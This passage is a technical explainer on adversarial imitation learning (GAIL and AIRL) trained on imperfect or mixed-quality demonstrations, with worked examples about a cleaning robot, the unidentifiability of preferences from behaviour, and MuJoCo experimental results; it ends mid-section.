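# Adversarial imitation learning from suboptimal and mixed-quality demonstrations

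## How adversarial imitation learning works

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to do a task from recordings of a person or program attempting it. The agent gets feedback from a classifier instead of a score for its attempts. The classifier is trained alongside the agent to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the recorded behaviour, and the agent improves by making the two harder to distinguish. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, the method that most later work starts from. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposed AIRL, a variant that also yields a reward function.

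The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize it. This works when someone can write the reward down, and driving is the standard example of a task where that is difficult. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that it is easy to list what good driving depends on (speed, the other cars, the terrain) but hard to state the exact reward, while recordings of people driving are plentiful.

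### States, actions, reward and return

Suppose a cleaning robot is in a hallway and should be in its charging dock. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, here the hallway or the dock, and takes an *action*. In the hallway it can go, which moves it to the dock, or wait, which leaves it in the hallway. In the dock it can only charge, and it never leaves. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* assigns a number to each state-action pair, for example 1 for charging and 0 for anything else.

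The *return* of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with each step's reward weighted by γ, the discount, times the weight of the step before. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes to the dock at once has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. A robot in the hallway that goes to the dock with probability 1/2 at each step, and otherwise waits, has an average return of about 8.2.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an attempt at the task. The imitation learner is given a set of demonstrations and can run its own policy in the environment any number of times, but it never receives the reward.

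### The occupancy measure

Adversarial imitation compares policies by where they spend their time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is the expected number of times that π visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

For the two robots it comes to this:

| State and action | Goes at once | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
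| hallway, go | 1 | 0.91 |
| hallway, wait | 0 | 0.91 |
| dock, charge | 9 | 8.18 |

Each column adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over state-action pairs, written p. The return is the sum of the column's entries, each multiplied by its reward. Since only charging gives a reward, the bottom row is the return.

A policy has one occupancy measure. Less obviously, the reverse holds as well. Syed and colleagues consider any table of non-negative numbers that obeys a bookkeeping rule: the discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead into it. (For the coin-tossing robot in the hallway, 1.82 = 1 + 0.9 × 0.91.) They prove that every such table is the occupancy measure of a policy, and that dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers the policy:

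π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

For the coin-tosser, this gives 0.91/1.82, or one half, as it should. The formula determines the policy only in states the policy reaches, but its actions in other states have no effect on its return. So a learner that reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure also reproduces the demonstrator's policy. The learner can estimate the occupancy measure without knowing the demonstrator's action probabilities, because the recorded state-action pairs are a sample from it.

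### The GAIL objective

GAIL has two parts, both neural networks in practice: the learner's policy π and a *discriminator* D, which takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. Write p_π for the learner's normalised occupancy measure and p_E for the demonstrator's (E for "expert", the literature's usual word). In this notation, which Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use, the objective reads

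min over π, max over D:  E_{p_π}[log D(s, a)] + E_{p_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator raises the sum of the first two terms by giving high values to the learner's pairs and low values to the demonstrator's, while the policy tries to lower it. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out (λ = 0) on all but one of the tasks they tried.

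In each round of training, the learner runs its current policy in the environment and records the state-action pairs. The discriminator takes a gradient step to better separate those pairs from the demonstrations. The learner then takes one reinforcement learning step with −log D(s, a) as its reward, which is high when the discriminator attributes the pair to the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning also credits an action for the later pairs it leads to. For this step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move at once, since the direction of each step is a noisy estimate from a limited number of sampled trajectories. The rounds repeat until the policy stops improving.

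What does this procedure minimise? The answer comes from generative adversarial networks, the image-generation technique that GAIL adapts. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. In GAIL's convention it is

D(s, a) = p_π(s, a) / (p_π(s, a) + p_E(s, a))

Suppose the demonstrator is the robot that goes at once and the untrained learner is the coin-tosser. Only the learner ever waits, so the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for waiting, and the reward for waiting is −log 1 = 0. It outputs about 0.48 for going and for charging, so the reward for each is 0.74. The learner can raise its total reward only by waiting less. Once it stops waiting, the discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair that occurs, so every pair earns the same reward, 0.69, and the learner can't increase its total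 any further.

Putting the ideal discriminator back into the objective, with the entropy term set aside, leaves

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_π, p_E)

where JSD is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To compute it, average the two distributions into a midpoint m, then take the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of each from m: ½KL(p_π ‖ m) + ½KL(p_E ‖ m). (Ho and Ermon drop the halves in their definition, so the factor of 2 disappears from their version.) It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For the coin-tosser and the prompt robot it is about 0.03, against a ceiling of log 2, or 0.69, for two policies with no state-action pair in common. With an ideal discriminator, then, the learner minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its own occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, and by the theorem above the only way to reach zero is to adopt the demonstrator's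 policy.

Real training falls short of this ideal because the discriminator takes only one step per round, never reaching its optimum, and because the demonstrations are a finite sample. Ho and Ermon note that exactly matching a finite sample would be undesirable, because in a large environment the recordings omit most of the pairs the demonstrator might visit, and the learner would have to avoid them all. A neural discriminator reduces this problem to the extent that it treats similar pairs alike.

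### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and AIRL

At the end of successful training, GAIL's discriminator outputs ½ for everything, so it doesn't show what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, but too many rewards fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator chooses better behaviour exponentially more often. In an environment without chance, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its total reward. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely; one with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with three more units is about 20 times as likely. Fitting the reward then means finding the one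 under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The model allows for mistakes, provided that those that lose more reward are rarer.

GAIL builds on a later version of the same model. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward with no restriction on its form, and then training a policy on that reward, produces the policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure. GAIL learns that policy directly, without first inferring a reward.

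AIRL puts the reward back by fixing the shape of the discriminator. Fu and colleagues write it as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is a neural network and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action, which the program can look up. This D is near 1 on the *demonstrator's* pairs, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which with this form of D simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term is a bonus for taking improbable actions, which keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. The learner is therefore doing ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) class AIRL as minimising the backward Kullback-Leibler divergence, whereas GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence.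 The two divergences weigh mismatches differently, but both are zero only when the occupancy measures agree.

When they do agree, D is ½ everywhere, so exp f(s, a) must equal the demonstrator's action probability. Under the maximum-entropy model the logarithm of that probability is the *advantage* of the action, meaning how much more it is worth than the state it starts from. An advantage is a legitimate reward, since it singles out the right policy, but it has the particular environment baked into it. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

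f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms cancel along a trajectory except at its ends, so they do not affect which policy is best, and they can absorb the parts of the reward that are specific to the environment. If the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, g equals the true reward plus a constant. To test whether the learned reward still worked in a changed environment, Fu and colleagues learned g on a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on g. This policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant. When the environment was the same in training and testing, they found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL.

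### Behavioural cloning and the test beds

The main baseline for adversarial imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It takes little compute and needs neither a discriminator nor interaction with the environment. However, its errors compound because a small mistake puts the agent in a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is worse. An adversarial learner runs its own policy during training, so it encounters the consequences of its mistakes then, but this requires a lot of interaction with the environment. GAIL needed about as much as reinforcement learning from the true reward.

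Most experiments use either MuJoCo or Atari games. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of simple robots, such as a one-legged hopper, an ant or a humanoid, usually to make them run. In Atari games, the agent sees the screen image and controls a joystick, and the game score is the reward. The experimenters know the true reward in both settings but hide it from the learner, so they can measure afterwards how good the imitation is. On the MuJoCo humanoid, Ho and Ermon's cloned policies never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance (on a scale where random actions score 0), while GAIL equalled the demonstrator at every data set size they tried. On Reacher, a simulated arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL did.

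Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, still treat cloning and adversarial imitation as the two main families of the field, and say the adversarial family often performs better when demonstrations are few. However, they call the benefit of practising in the environment "poorly understood" and offer new bounds on how much data it saves. Chirra and colleagues agree that adversarial methods do well with few demonstrations, and say the usual complaint is that training is unstable.

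### The assumption about the demonstrator

All of this assumes that the demonstrator is worth imitating, and Fu and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. The experiments above come close to meeting that assumption, because their demonstrators were programs already trained on the true reward. But the GAIL objective doesn't depend on whether the assumption holds. It compares the learner's state-action pairs with the recorded ones and doesn't include the true reward. Return is the sum of reward times occupancy, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure earns the same return, whatever the reward is and however low that return may be. Non-optimal demonstrations therefore produce a non-optimal policy that repeats the demonstrator's errors. Wu and colleagues list this as a weakness of GAIL, and they think most available demonstrations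 are imperfect.

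## What makes demonstrations imperfect, and why behaviour alone does not show which parts are errors

Wu and colleagues use professional basketball to show that imperfect demonstrations are common. An NBA game has 14.3 turnovers on average, not counting mistakes that go unrecorded. They attribute these mistakes to limited attention and distraction, since people may know the right action and still not take it every time. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, also describe demonstrators who do a task well by hand but struggle to steer a robot through it, and others who lack the timing, precision or physical ability to do it well at all. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imitating the Imperfect* that skill varies widely among the drivers in driving records.

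These imperfections differ in whether the recordings contain any optimal behaviour. Suppose the owners of the cleaning robot steer it to its dock by remote control.

| Kind of imperfection | Example | Optimal behaviour in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of good and bad sources | Recordings of a sound robot pooled with recordings of a faulty one | Yes, the share that comes from the sound robot |
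| Several demonstrators of unknown and differing skill | Fifty owners each send in recordings | Yes, if some of them sometimes steer optimally, but nobody knows which recordings those are |
| Random slips | An owner presses the wrong button one time in twenty | Yes, most actions, though few long recordings are free of slips |
| Systematic error | An owner nearly always takes the long way round one particular table | Yes elsewhere, but hardly any at that table |
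| Failed trajectories | The battery runs out before the robot reaches the dock | Sometimes, up to the point where the attempt went wrong |
| One uniformly mediocre demonstrator | An owner steers at half speed throughout | Possibly none |

The rows overlap. A trajectory can fail because of a slip, a habit, or bad luck without any error. The mediocre owner is the hardest case, because selecting the best recordings can't help when none of them is optimal. To do better than this owner, a learner has to work out what the owner was trying to achieve. Brown and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator is trying, "possibly unsuccessfully", to maximise the true reward.

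### The mixture model

Most of the methods that weight demonstrations by quality assume a mixture of sources. Wu and colleagues write the normalised occupancy measure of the whole data set as

p(s, a) = α · p_opt(s, a) + (1 − α) · p_non(s, a)

Here p_opt belongs to an optimal policy, α is the share of the data that came from that policy, and p_non is an average over the non-optimal policies that supplied the rest.

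Suppose half the data come from the robot that goes to its dock at once and half from the robot that tosses a coin at each step. Out of 1,000 recorded pairs, about 95 are "go", 45 are "wait" and 859 are "charge". The coin-tosser produced all 45 "wait" pairs, 45 of the "go" pairs and 409 of the "charge" pairs. Its "go" and "charge" pairs are non-optimal under the model, even though going and charging are what the optimal robot does, because "non-optimal" describes the policy that produced a pair rather than the action in it.

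Pan and colleagues extend the model to several demonstrators by giving each demonstrator i a separate share:

p_i(s, a) = α_i · p_opt(s, a) + (1 − α_i) · p_non(s, a)

α_i is the expertise of demonstrator i. It is unknown and differs between demonstrators, but p_opt and p_non are the same for everyone. This is a strong assumption because it means that a poor driver and a fair driver make the same mistakes in the same proportions, and the poor driver just makes more of them.

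### Bad trajectories and bad steps

Pooling good and bad recordings differs from recording one person who sometimes errs, because each error changes which states come next. Pan and colleagues say in a footnote that their mixture is a statistical one over recorded samples, and that it differs from the occupancy measure a demonstrator's policy would produce in the environment.

Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two robots gives an average of 0.45 discounted waits per run. A single robot that picks one of the two policies with equal probability at each step goes with probability 3/4 and averages only 0.32 discounted waits. Both data sets are half optimal in some sense, but in the pooled one a slow robot stays slow for its whole run, so it spends longer in the hallway and contributes more waits.

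The gap is much larger when mistakes are hard to undo. Suppose the robot must take 20 steps along the edge of a staircase to reach the dock, and a wrong button press at any step makes it fall. If 5% of the recordings come from a faulty robot that always falls, the other 95% reach the dock. If instead a single owner makes all the recordings and presses the wrong button with probability 5% at each step, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of them reach the dock.

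The mixture model poorly describes the owner's actions after a fall. Steering towards the ramp may be the best possible action at the bottom of the stairs. But an optimal policy never gets there, so p_opt is zero for that state-action pair and the model assigns it to the non-optimal source. A learner that might fall down the stairs could still use that pair.

### Why more recordings do not settle it

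When recordings show an owner taking the long way round the table, one viewer might call it a bad habit and another might guess that the owner wants to spare the rug. Both explanations fit the recordings, and no number of further recordings of the same behaviour would settle which is right.

Part of the difficulty is that even a flawless demonstrator's behaviour fits many rewards. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour optimal. Observing the optimal policy in enough different environments can remove other ambiguities.

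Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a further ambiguity, which comes from allowing the demonstrator to err, and which observation in more environments need not remove. They split a demonstrator into a reward R and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's competence and all of the biases. An observer sees the policy π and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it:

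planner(R) = π

They assume that the observer knows both π and the environment perfectly, which is the most favourable case. They then prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can return π no matter what reward it receives. The owner might therefore want the robot to charge, to spare the rug, or to run its battery flat, and for each of these goals some planner would produce exactly the steering seen in the recordings.

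Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, which is how much less return a policy gets than the best policy. For any policy an agent adopts, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. An observer that can't exclude any reward therefore can't exclude regret this large, whatever policy it adopts.

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and the usual way to exclude cheats is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. By this measure the cheats do very well. One of them combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that just follows π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and its planner takes the action with the highest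 immediate reward. A third reverses both, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and a planner that picks the lowest reward. Each takes only a few symbols more than π, and no explanation of π can be much shorter than π. (This assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the maximum" are short.)

The reversal also works on sensible explanations. An owner who wants the robot docked and steers fairly well would behave exactly like one who wants it kept out of the dock and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions differ in length by only about two minus signs.

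Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is weaker. They argue that a full account of human error needs a lot of detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree, across and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive someone's goals from their behaviour.

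These points show that the true explanation is complicated, but the conjecture needs it to be more complicated than the degenerate ones. If the behaviour really came from a goal and a flawed way of pursuing it, the shortest program for π might compute π from those two parts. The degenerate explanations, which contain π, would then be slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that the true explanation must also specify how far each action falls short, which adds to its length. Neither side has a proof. But even if the objection is right, simplicity would favour the true explanation over its reversal by only a few symbols, which is a small margin to rely on when choosing a robot's goals.

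### Noisy rationality, tested on a slip and on a habit

The best reply to this argument is that no working method considers every possible planner. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which they call *normative assumptions*. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones, combined with data, might be enough to identify errors. Anyone designing a method therefore has to choose which assumption about errors to make.

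The usual choice is *noisy rationality*, the assumption behind the maximum-entropy model that better behaviour is exponentially more likely. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this fixes the planner, so the observer only has to find the reward. They report that noisy rationality explains human behaviour on various data sets better than perfect rationality does. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts AIRL among the algorithms based on this assumption that have scaled to large environments. The more cautious Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability for every reward compatible with the demonstrations, but the primer notes that it had worked only in small and simple settings.

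To see how an observer who assumes noisy rationality interprets errors, suppose the owner can go straight past the table or take the long way round, and that going straight is really better. The observer assumes the odds of going straight are e^d, where d is how much more valuable the straight route is, then counts how often the owner takes each route and solves for d.

An owner who occasionally presses the wrong button might go straight 19 times out of 20. Then d = ln 19, or about 2.9, so the estimate correctly favours the straight route and treats the one detour as noise.

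An owner with a bad habit might go straight only once in 20 times. The same calculation then gives d = −2.9, so the estimate favours the detour as strongly as it favoured the straight route before. If the habit persists, another thousand recordings will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe more generally how repeated suboptimal actions distort an inference that assumes noisy rationality. In this example, the inference favours the wrong route whenever the owner errs more than half the time.

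Even when slips are random, the size of the estimate can be far off. Noisy rationality implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but a sticky button sticks just as often beside a staircase as anywhere else. If 5% of presses go wrong there too, the estimated penalty for falling down the stairs is again 2.9, however large the true penalty is.

An assumption about the reward can let an observer identify some habits as errors. Suppose the home has ten tables, and the owner goes straight 95% of the time at nine of them but habitually detours at the tenth. If the observer assumes that a detour lowers the reward by the same amount at every table, the pooled rate of going straight is 86% and d is 1.8. The straight route then has the higher estimated reward at every table, and the owner's behaviour at the tenth looks like an anomaly. But if the tenth table stands on a rug that the owner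 wants to protect, the recordings are the same and the pooled estimate is wrong. To choose between the two models, an observer needs to know about the rug from a source other than the recordings.

So the reply holds in many practical cases. Modest assumptions are enough when errors are a minority of the choices in a given situation, or when they occur only in a minority of the situations that share the same reward. They are not enough when the demonstrator makes a mistake nearly every time the situation arises and no other behaviour provides evidence about it. This is dangerous because an observer with the wrong model gets no warning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a mistaken model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

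### A scorer that may call the bad data good

In the method of Pan and colleagues, modest assumptions remove nearly all of the ambiguity. The method trains a scorer, a network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the optimal policy. Without labels marking pairs as good or bad, the scorer learns from which demonstrator supplied each pair. This works because demonstrators of different skill supply good and bad pairs in different proportions.

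This can separate the data into two groups, but it can't show which group is the good one. Swapping p_opt and p_non in the formula for p_i and replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i leaves each demonstrator's data unchanged. A scorer that mistakes the bad group for the good one therefore fits the data as well as a correct scorer. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed owner, although the problem here is to split a data set into groups, not a person into goals and competence.

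In the main experiment, the six demonstrators have expertise levels of 0.10, 0.26, 0.42, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.90. Subtracting each level from 1 gives the same six numbers in reverse order, so even someone who knew the list of levels couldn't detect the inversion from it. In a second experiment, all the levels lie between 0.05 and 0.15. Someone who knew that most of these data were bad could tell the right answer from its inversion, but someone who assumed that most were good, as in some earlier methods, would pick the inversion.

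Pan and colleagues resolve this by showing an expert a few pairs with the scorer's labels and flipping all the labels if most of those shown are wrong. They used five such queries in the main experiments and found that one did comparably well. On the simulated ant with widely varying demonstrators, the final return was 5,434 with one query, 6,085 with five and 5,882 with nine. With uniformly poor demonstrators, the returns were 5,810, 5,932 and 6,131, so extra queries did not consistently raise the return across the two settings. One query can be enough because the only open question is whether the labels are reversed, and because on the ant with widely varying demonstrators the scorer had already sorted more than 99% of the pairs into the right groups.

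Only one question remains open because the other assumptions are strong. The demonstrators must differ in skill, and they must all draw on the same two sources. Pan and colleagues also assume *anchor points*, which are pairs that almost certainly came from one particular source, and they need some for each source. Without these, the split isn't unique. For example, data from two demonstrators with expertise 0.1 and 0.9 could be explained equally well by treating each demonstrator as a pure source, with expertise 0 and 1. Every pair from the better demonstrator would then count as optimal. The cleaning robots fail this condition. Waiting identifies the coin-tosser, but no pair identifies the robot that goes at once, because the coin-tosser also goes and charges.

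### How experiments manufacture imperfection

To check whether a scorer is right, experimenters need to know which pairs were good, so they usually make the imperfect data themselves. Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward of each MuJoCo task using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy, early in training and another at the end, and used the early one as the non-optimal policy and the final one as the optimal policy.

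| Task | Return of final checkpoint | Return of early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 554 |

Each "demonstrator" is a set of 5,000 state-action pairs drawn from the two checkpoints in a chosen proportion. A demonstrator with expertise 0.26, for example, has 1,300 pairs from the final checkpoint and 3,700 from the early one.

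Using a half-trained policy for the non-optimal demonstrations is an improvement on the random actions used in some earlier work. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors have structure, since a person may struggle with one skill without acting randomly in general. A half-trained policy's errors also have structure, because it tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation. It earns far less reward than the final policy, but its actions are still better than random.

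However, the recipe leaves out many kinds of human error. One early checkpoint supplies every bad pair, so all six demonstrators make the same mistakes, whereas fifty drivers would presumably have many different bad habits. The errors also come from too little training on the correct reward. Armstrong and Mindermann list human errors with other causes, such as overconfidence, forgetfulness and false beliefs, which more practice on the right goal wouldn't necessarily fix. Finally, the data don't include a competent demonstrator who slips, lands in an unfamiliar state and recovers, because each pair comes from a policy that is either good throughout or bad throughout.

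The two checkpoints may also be unusually easy to tell apart. The early one earns a tenth to a quarter of the final one's return, and a robot that moves so much worse probably spends much of its time in different positions. With widely varying demonstrators, the scorer classified at least 99.9% of pairs correctly on all four tasks after its initial training. When every demonstrator was poor, accuracy at that stage fell to between 86% and 97%. On the walker, more than half of the pairs the scorer labelled optimal came from the early checkpoint, though later training corrected most of these errors. A basketball player's bad pass might be harder to spot than a half-trained walker, because it comes from the same position as a good one.

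Most importantly, every demonstrator in these experiments supplies some data from the final checkpoint, a policy that reinforcement learning trained to the end on the true reward. Even the worst demonstrator, with expertise 0.05, supplies 250 pairs from it. The experiments therefore test whether a learner can find good behaviour among bad, but not what happens when every demonstrator has the same bad habit or when the only demonstrator is mediocre. Human demonstrations, which some work on learning from rankings uses, can have both problems.

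## Why GAIL and AIRL reproduce the errors they are shown

Suppose an adversarial learner trains on a mixed data set whose state-action pairs are not labeled as good or bad. If training succeeds completely, the learner's return equals the average return of the policies that produced the data, weighted by how much data each one supplied.

### The averaging argument

On mixed data, GAIL's target is p, the distribution of the whole data set, errors included. No single source produced p, so it isn't obvious that a single policy can match it, but one always can. By the theorem of Syed and colleagues, a non-negative table is an occupancy measure if it obeys the bookkeeping rule, which in symbols is

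Σ_a ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Write this equation once for the optimal source and once for the non-optimal one, multiply the first by α and the second by 1 − α, and add them. The starting terms add up to αμ(s) + (1 − α)μ(s) = μ(s), so the mixture obeys the same rule and must be the occupancy measure of some policy. (This requires all sources to start in the same way and act in the same environment. If one robot has a slipping wheel, its actions lead elsewhere, and the pooled data may match no policy.)

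The return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so it mixes in the same proportions. Writing J for return, a learner that matches p earns

J = α · J_opt + (1 − α) · J_non

For the cleaning robots, pooling equal amounts of data gives an average of 0.95 discounted "go" pairs and 0.45 "wait" pairs per run. A perfect imitator therefore goes with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.45), or 0.68. Its return is 8.6, halfway between the prompt robot's 9 and the coin-tosser's 8.2. The imitator matches the averages of the recorded runs, but it follows the same intermediate policy in every run, whereas half of the recorded runs come from the prompt robot and half from the coin-tosser.

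If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's return differs from the demonstrations' average return by at most d/(1 − γ), where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their discounted state-action distributions. A learner that closely matches the demonstrations therefore can't do much better or worse than their average.

The argument assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity, which Wu and colleagues state as the condition for GAIL's objective to equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It also assumes enough data to estimate p accurately, exact optimisation, and a policy network that can represent the mixture. A weaker discriminator might fail to detect some differences, and the learner could then converge to a policy that doesn't match p. But nothing in the objective would make that policy better than the average. For example, if the discriminator detects only differences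 in average speed, the learner can vary everything else, which could make the policy better or worse.

### An example with one state and two actions

Consider a task with a single state and two actions, Good and Error. The optimal policy always picks Good, and a poor policy picks it 40% of the time. If a third of the data comes from the optimal policy, the share of Good in the data is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6

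GAIL's target is therefore a policy that errs 40% of the time. The table shows the rewards an ideal discriminator assigns to learners that pick Good at various rates.

| Learner picks Good | Reward for Good | Reward for Error | Divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.020 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 0.47 | unlimited | 0.164 |

When the learner chooses Good less than 60% of the time, Good gets the higher reward and the learner improves. Above 60%, Error gets the higher reward, because the learner errs less often than the demonstrator and the discriminator is therefore more likely to classify an error as the demonstrator's. These rewards would push a learner away from the optimal policy even if it found it. The poor policy even scores better on the objective than the optimal policy, with a divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.164.

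### The reward that AIRL recovers

One might hope that AIRL avoids this problem, since it infers a reward. But when AIRL's training succeeds, exp f(s, a) equals the probability of the action in the data. In the example, f is ln 0.6 for Good and ln 0.4 for Error, so Good is ahead by only

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The gap in f between the good and bad actions reflects how often the error occurs, not how much harm it does. AIRL's learner gets a bonus for randomness and picks each action with probability proportional to e^f, so it again chooses Good 60% of the time. Training a new policy on f without the bonus could do better, but only where f favours the right action.

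If the optimal policy supplied 10% of the data, the share of Good would fall to 46%, and f would be 0.16 higher for the error than for Good. In this example, f becomes higher for the error once the optimal policy's share of the data drops below one sixth.

With more than one state, such reversals can occur even when most of the data is optimal, because good and bad policies spend their time in different places. Suppose 90% of the data is optimal, but the optimal policy spends 1% of its time in one corner of the house and the poor policy spends 50% of its time there. Of the pairs recorded in that corner, only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.05), or 15%, come from the optimal policy. If the poor policy picks Good there 40% of the time, Good makes up 49% of the actions in the corner, and f slightly favours the error. In a corner that only the poor policy visits, f reflects how often that policy picks each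 action.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) draw the same conclusion about maximum-entropy methods in general. These methods search for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, so the learner's performance depends on the demonstrator's. Pan and colleagues didn't include AIRL in their experiments, so the conclusion about AIRL relies on the derivation.

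### GAIL on mixed data

Pan and colleagues ran GAIL on their mixtures of an early and a final checkpoint. The final checkpoint supplied half of the 30,000 pairs in one test and a tenth in the other. They also trained GAIL on the final checkpoint's pairs alone, which requires labels that a real learner wouldn't have. The dataset average they report is the two checkpoints' returns weighted by their shares, as in the formula for J.

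| Task | Good share | Early checkpoint | Weighted average | GAIL, all data | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 1,266 | 4,016 | 1,387 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,266 | 1,816 | 1,440 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 4,030 | 9,989 | 3,036 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 4,030 | 5,222 | 3,163 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 42 | 191 | 77 | 294 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 42 | 71 | 37 | 244 |
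| Walker | 50% | 554 | 3,097 | 949 | 3,703 |
| Walker | 10% | 554 | 1,063 | 738 | 3,533 |

Poor data lowered GAIL's return in all eight comparisons. Training on the good pairs alone gave a return about three to six and a half times as high as training on all the data. On Ant, when 10% of the pairs were good, GAIL's return was 5,542 with the 3,000 good pairs alone and 1,440 with the 27,000 poor pairs added.

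Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2019. They pooled equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, so α was about one third, as in the one-state example. They scored a random fifth of the pairs for how likely each was to be optimal, then trained GAIL on that fifth twice, once ignoring the scores and once using them as weights. The weighted version earned more reward on every task. Both versions used the same pairs, so the gain must have come from changing the target distribution, as the averaging argument implies. The weighted version still levelled off at about 0.2 on the walker, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of scored pairs.

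### Why GAIL fell below the average

The formula for J predicted the numbers in Pan and colleagues' results poorly. GAIL's return was below the weighted average in all eight cases, and only 30% to 40% of it when the data were evenly mixed. The share of good data also mattered less than the formula predicts. Reducing that share from 50% to 10% roughly halves the weighted average on Ant and HalfCheetah, but GAIL's return on both barely changed.

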